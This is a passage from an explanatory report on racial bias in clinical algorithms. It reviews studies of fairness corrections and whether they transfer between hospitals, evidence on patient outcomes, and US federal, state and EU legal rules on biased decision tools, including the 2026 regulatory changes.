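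Recent medical studies report smaller gaps, but the results depend on what they measure. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested reweighing, a fairness constraint and separate thresholds on models that predict which patients will stop taking medication for opioid addiction too early. Separate thresholds cut the difference between Black and White patients' false positive rates to 0.56 percentage points in the simplest model, but the difference was still 19.89 points in a neural network. Smaller gaps often came with more errors for at least one group, and in some cases the false positive rate rose for both groups as the gap shrank.

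A method that improves one model can also make another worse. In the same study, reweighing cut the gap between younger and older patients from 10.75 to 2.63 points in one model but widened it from 4.39 to 7.40 in another.

The most encouraging results come from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the finding, the patient characteristic and the correction method. One method concentrates training on whichever group has the most errors. Another adds a second network that predicts a patient's group from the first network's internal data, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail.

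In uncorrected models for detecting an enlarged heart, the false negative rate differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several corrections closed that gap while the AUC stayed about the same, so a correction need not make a model worse at ranking patients. But other measures got worse. Among models for classifying X-rays as normal or abnormal, those with smaller racial gaps in missed illness tended to have larger racial gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.64), as expected from the theorems about conflicting definitions of fairness.

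An unchanged AUC is also weak evidence that a correction did no harm. AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients, so moving a cut-off can't affect it. The invented hospital could stop helping 120 sick patients and still truthfully report a smaller gap and an unchanged AUC. To rule out levelling down, a study has to give each group's error rates before and after the correction. AEquity's developers published each group's AUC, so readers can tell that some of the gaps shrank because White patients' results got worse.

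### Corrections that fail at another hospital

Hospitals often buy models that someone else has trained and corrected. Yang and colleagues tested whether their corrected models stayed fair on X-rays from other places, including Stanford, Spain and Vietnam. The models with the best overall accuracy in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as well. In 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient characteristic, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In 3 more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere.

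An earlier version of the paper, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), gives the example of a model trained at Stanford that wrongly reported "no finding" about equally often for sick men and sick women there. On X-rays from Boston, that error became 0.8 percentage points more common for men and 3.9 points more common for women, opening a gap of about three points.

The evidence is narrower for race because only two of the six X-ray collections, those from Boston and Stanford, recorded it. The study therefore can't show how well a correction for race would work in a wider range of hospitals.

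A correction that makes an algorithm fair for the patients on whom the developer tested it may not make it fair for others. A threshold that equalises the rate of missed illness between groups at one hospital may not do so at another where one group's patients arrive sicker or have their X-rays taken on different machines. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues argue that a correction's success depends strongly on how the two settings differ. In two medical applications, they found cases where the differences were more complex than researchers often assume.

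A buyer therefore needs to repeat the audit on its own patients. A developer who can't test models elsewhere can favor those whose internal data reveals least about patients' age, race or sex. Yang and colleagues found that such models were often the fairest at new hospitals, although choosing one doesn't guarantee fairness.

### What happened to the patients

Equal error rates are useful only if they lead to better care. In September 2020 the US Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review how clinical algorithms affect racial inequality. The resulting review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), searched 11,500 records and found 58 relevant studies.

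Seventeen of the studies that Tipton and colleagues reviewed examined whether algorithms change racial disparities in care or health. Five found that algorithms may narrow disparities, eleven found that they may maintain or widen them, and one found no effect. Researchers tend to study algorithms they already suspect, and the eleven include studies of algorithms that merely left an existing disparity in place, so these counts don't show that two-thirds of medical algorithms do harm. Tipton and colleagues judged all 17 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias in their methods.

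The best result came from a score that doesn't include race, which US hospitals use to decide who gets a lung transplant. Tipton and colleagues report that before its introduction, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of White patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%. The gap almost vanished without levelling down, since both groups did much better. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other improvements in care may explain some of the change.

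More worryingly, three studies found that scores for rationing intensive care in an emergency overestimated Black patients' risk of dying compared with White patients'. A hospital that used these scores to reserve ventilators for the patients most likely to survive could therefore have wrongly denied them to Black patients. The studies estimated the effects of using the scores and did not follow patients whom a hospital had turned away.

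The review also covered 44 studies of ways to reduce bias, 24 of which removed race from an algorithm. At most nine used methods like the ones in this section: four recalibrated an algorithm with more representative patients, two used separate algorithms or thresholds, and three changed the statistical technique. No strategy was clearly the best, and Tipton and colleagues concluded that success depends on the algorithm, the illness, the patients and the setting.

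A broader review, *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023), examined 109 articles from 2011 to 2022 and also found no agreement on a single best practice. Only 45 of the articles reported practical applications, and the rest were frameworks, reviews and opinion pieces. Looking for a universal method is probably a mistake, since statistical fixes such as reweighting and recalibration won't repair a faulty oximeter or find undiagnosed illness.

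The largest gap in the evidence is how corrections affect patients' health. Only 7 of the 58 studies in the federal review involved patients whose care an algorithm had guided or reported what happened to patients, and only four of those seven were about reducing bias. The other 51 estimated effects by simulation, which assumes that doctors will follow the corrected score and that patients will get the care it recommends. Those assumptions can be wrong, as at Stanford, where referrals to specialists didn't change with the new kidney equation.

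The evidence has not improved much since. The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy describes a review of 63 studies by University of Pennsylvania researchers. Of those studies, 51 were modelling exercises and one was a randomised trial. More trials would be feasible, because a health system rarely has to change all its software at once. It could give a corrected score to half its clinics, chosen at random, and keep the old one at the rest. After a year it could compare, for each racial group, how many sick patients were treated, how many healthy patients had unnecessary tests, and how many patients were hospitalised.

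## What the law requires and forbids

A US hospital that finds racial bias in an algorithm could face a legal challenge over either the biased tool or its correction. The main federal rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital.

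In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The official text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), defines these as any automated or non-automated tool, method or technology that supports clinical decisions. Crowell's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the definition covers language models, risk scores and the paper flowcharts that nurses use for triage. According to the National Law Review, it excludes software for billing, scheduling or staffing that is unrelated to patient care.

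The rule gives hospitals, doctors and insurers three duties:

1. They must not discriminate through the use of these tools.
2. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected characteristic.
3. For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The first duty began on 5 July 2024 and the other two on 1 May 2025.

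The second duty depends on a tool's inputs, not its results. A hospital has to look for a kidney equation with a race multiplier, but not for a program like Impact Pro, the algorithm that made the subject famous, because it never used race. The first duty still applies to such programs. Chest X-ray models are harder to classify, because the images contain information about race even though nobody entered it.

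The rule does not define "reasonable efforts". HHS said when it issued the rule that it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A hospital may keep race in a model, but it should be able to explain why. Hospitals have little research to guide their choice of correction. In the review by Cary and colleagues, only seven articles compared techniques for reducing racial bias, and one described a correction in clinical use.

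### What federal agencies have withdrawn

The tools rule is still in force. A court struck down parts of the wider 2024 regulation in October 2025, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register on 2 June 2026 that the other provisions "remain in force".

Enforcement is less certain. HHS can investigate complaints and, if a hospital won't comply, begin cutting off its federal funding. But shortly before the May 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS had removed several online compliance guides and that its intentions had become less clear. HHS does not appear to have announced any finding against a hospital under the tools rule.

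HHS made a larger change on 23 July 2026, when it ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it affects one group worse than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. The Department of Justice (2025) had rescinded parts of its own Title VI rules the previous December. HHS argued that its disparate-impact rules went beyond the law Congress passed and encouraged "racial balancing". Paula Stannard, who heads the HHS civil rights office, said the department would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

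Opponents say the change removes the most practical way to challenge a biased system. NHeLP, a health law advocacy group, warned in response to the Justice Department's rule that discriminatory effects in health care would become harder to identify and remedy. This concern is serious for algorithms because their developers rarely intend the bias. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, but only as part of the evidence that someone discriminated on purpose.

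LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, points out that the July rule amended only the Title VI regulations. But the rule probably weakens Section 1557 too. According to eCFR's *Discrimination prohibited*, the Section 1557 regulation takes its specific bans on racial discrimination from the Title VI regulations, so any ban HHS deletes from those presumably disappears from both. The counterargument is that the Section 1557 regulation also contains a general ban, which the list of specific bans does not limit. A court would have to decide whether the general ban covers unintended effects.

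Patients have even fewer options than the government. The Supreme Court ruled in Alexander v. Sandoval (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, and lower courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 gives them a broader right.

### Two corrections, two legal risks

Discrimination law also recognises claims of disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of their race. A tool that ignores race can still have a disparate impact, but using race to correct it may count as disparate treatment, depending on how the correction works.

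In the 2019 study, ranking patients by predicted chronic illness instead of predicted cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top 3%. Under the old effects provisions, HHS could have challenged a hospital's use of the cost label by showing that it passed over Black patients who were as sick as the White patients it chose, and that a better label was available. HHS would now have to show that the hospital meant to disadvantage Black patients, which would be very hard if the hospital didn't know about the bias. A hospital that knew and did nothing would be in a weaker position, although knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it.

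The new label itself is fairly safe legally because it applies one formula to everyone and doesn't use race. Courts examine the purpose behind neutral rules, so a White patient who lost a place could argue that the hospital chose the label to admit more Black patients. But the hospital would have a good reason for the change even if all its patients were White, because the new label is better at finding sick people. In a similar dispute, Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a selective school's race-neutral admissions policy against the claim that officials had designed it to admit fewer Asian American students. A hospital that tested several labels and picked the one with the highest Black share would take a greater legal risk than one that picked the label most closely related to illness.

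Separate thresholds are much more vulnerable to legal challenge. The hypothetical hospital from earlier sections could equalise its false negative rates by flagging 600 of the 800 low scorers in the first group and none in the second. A low scorer in the second group could then show that he would have had a 75% chance of a place if the hospital had recorded his race differently.

That is a clear case of disparate treatment. When the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), it required a compelling reason for using race and a close fit between that reason and the method. Unequal error rates would probably not justify using race here, because the hospital's scores are accurate and low scorers in both groups have the same 10% risk.

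The hospital would have a better defence if the same score corresponded to different real risks for different races, because separate cut-offs could then treat people with the same real risk alike. Its lawyers could argue that the aim was accuracy, not racial balance. Opponents would reply that the hospital was still judging individuals by a crude category and should find a measurement that makes race unnecessary, as cystatin C largely does in estimating kidney function. No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on such a correction, so a hospital would be wise to look for a better label or measurement first.

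Recent changes have made using race legally riskier. According to LeadingAge, the July rule also deleted a provision that had let organisations give "special consideration" to race when trying to reach groups they underserved. Section 1557 still allows voluntary steps to overcome past barriers if they are "nondiscriminatory", but a separate threshold might not qualify. In September, HHS (2026) found that Duke University's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. The case did not involve a clinical algorithm, and it remains unclear how HHS plans to handle biased software.

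The same reasoning can also be used against the older race-adjusted equations, since a kidney multiplier changes a patient's result because of race. An objection in principle to separate thresholds applies equally to the multiplier. The order that restored waiting time to Black transplant candidates also uses race, but it is easier to defend because it makes up for a specific loss that an earlier racial rule caused.

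### Lawsuits over kidney scores

Patients have sued over the kidney multiplier. In 2021, Jordan Crowley, a biracial man with kidney disease, sued Strong Memorial Hospital in Rochester, New York. In April 2023, Anthony Randall, a Black man waiting for a kidney, sued Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and the United Network for Organ Sharing, the contractor that ran the national waiting list. Randall sought to represent other Black candidates who had lost waiting time.

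The equation used race openly, so these claims don't depend on disparate impact, and the July 2026 rule does little to weaken them. But hospitals can reply that the equation was the accepted medical standard and that the multiplier reduced the average error for Black patients in the data used to develop it. A patient must also show that the multiplier caused the delay, which may require old laboratory results. Neither case appears to have led to an appeals court ruling on whether a race-adjusted equation is unlawful, and the transplant system's own ban on these equations has made such a ruling less urgent.

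### State laws

States may offer more protection than the federal rule does, and some still treat unequal effects as discrimination. New York's regulators took that view in their 2019 letter to UnitedHealth. In December 2025, the month the Justice Department rescinded parts of its own rules, New Jersey's civil rights division adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that also cover automated decision tools.

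California has a narrower law for insurers. Since January 2025, SB 1120 has required health plans that use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary to ensure that the software does not discriminate "directly or indirectly". In 2022, the state's attorney general wrote to 30 hospital chief executives to ask which algorithms their hospitals used and how they checked them for racial bias.

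Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that imposes a duty of reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in health care and other fields. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and later reconsidered its contents. A company that sells one model nationwide may therefore have to defend the model's unequal effects in some states but not others.

### The European Union's approach

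The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most of the responsibility on developers. Runquist includes a short guide to how advice for American hospitals corresponds to the Act.

| | US rule under Section 1557 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duty | Hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money | Developers |
| Which tools | Any tool that supports clinical decisions | High-risk AI, including emergency triage systems and medical devices that need outside approval |
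| What they must do | Look for tools that use race, and reduce the risk of discrimination | Examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them |
| When it applies | July 2024 and May 2025 | 2 December 2027 for triage and other listed uses, 2 August 2028 for medical devices |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. European privacy law generally restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, but the Act lets developers process it, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Where appropriate, developers will also have to tell buyers how well a system performs for particular groups.

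### What a hospital can find out about a model it buys

In the United States, the legal duty falls mainly on organisations that didn't build the model. A software company that receives no federal assistance isn't bound by Section 1557, even if its product causes discrimination. It may have other obligations, for example to the FDA if the software is a medical device. The FDA's guidance on pulse oximeters, however, isn't binding.

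Insurers are in a different position because they often design the tools and rules they use. An insurer that accepts federal money is generally responsible for all its operations, including its work for employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves. HHS said in the Federal Register (2024) that it would pursue the insurer if the insurer had designed a discriminatory feature of a health plan, and would refer the complaint to another agency if the employer had designed it.

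Until now, federal transparency rules have given hospitals some information about the models they buy. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that since January 2025, health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information to keep its federal certification. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers had to disclose whether a tool used specific demographic data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, known as model cards, to a nutrition label.

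The system had a weakness from the start because developers decided whether their own products counted as predictive tools, and ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, did not check individual products.

ONC is abolishing model cards. In December 2025 it proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model card requirements (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule of 26 October 2026 removed only 14 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still eliminated the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* scheduled the change to decision tools for the same date as the main rule.

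ONC expects the rule to save developers time and money, and says it will give hospitals more products to choose from. But hospitals will still have a duty to look for tools that use race, and they will lose a standard source of information about which tools do. That loss may also make the duty easier to satisfy formally, since HHS said it would consider what the developer had told the hospital.

Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts, and Runquist offers sample clauses and a checklist to use before buying. The most useful questions are what label the model predicts, whether race is an input, how its error rates and calibration differ by race, and whether the vendor will announce changes in advance. A large hospital group can refuse to buy without answers. Small rural hospitals have less bargaining power, and Runquist proposes a tiered approach for them.

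A hospital can also audit the model on its own patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Without an audit, it will find it hard to show that it made reasonable efforts. Some lawyers may worry that an audit creates evidence against the hospital, since HHS can use a racial disparity to help show intent. But a hospital that finds a gap and corrects it with a better label has a good defense against both kinds of claim.
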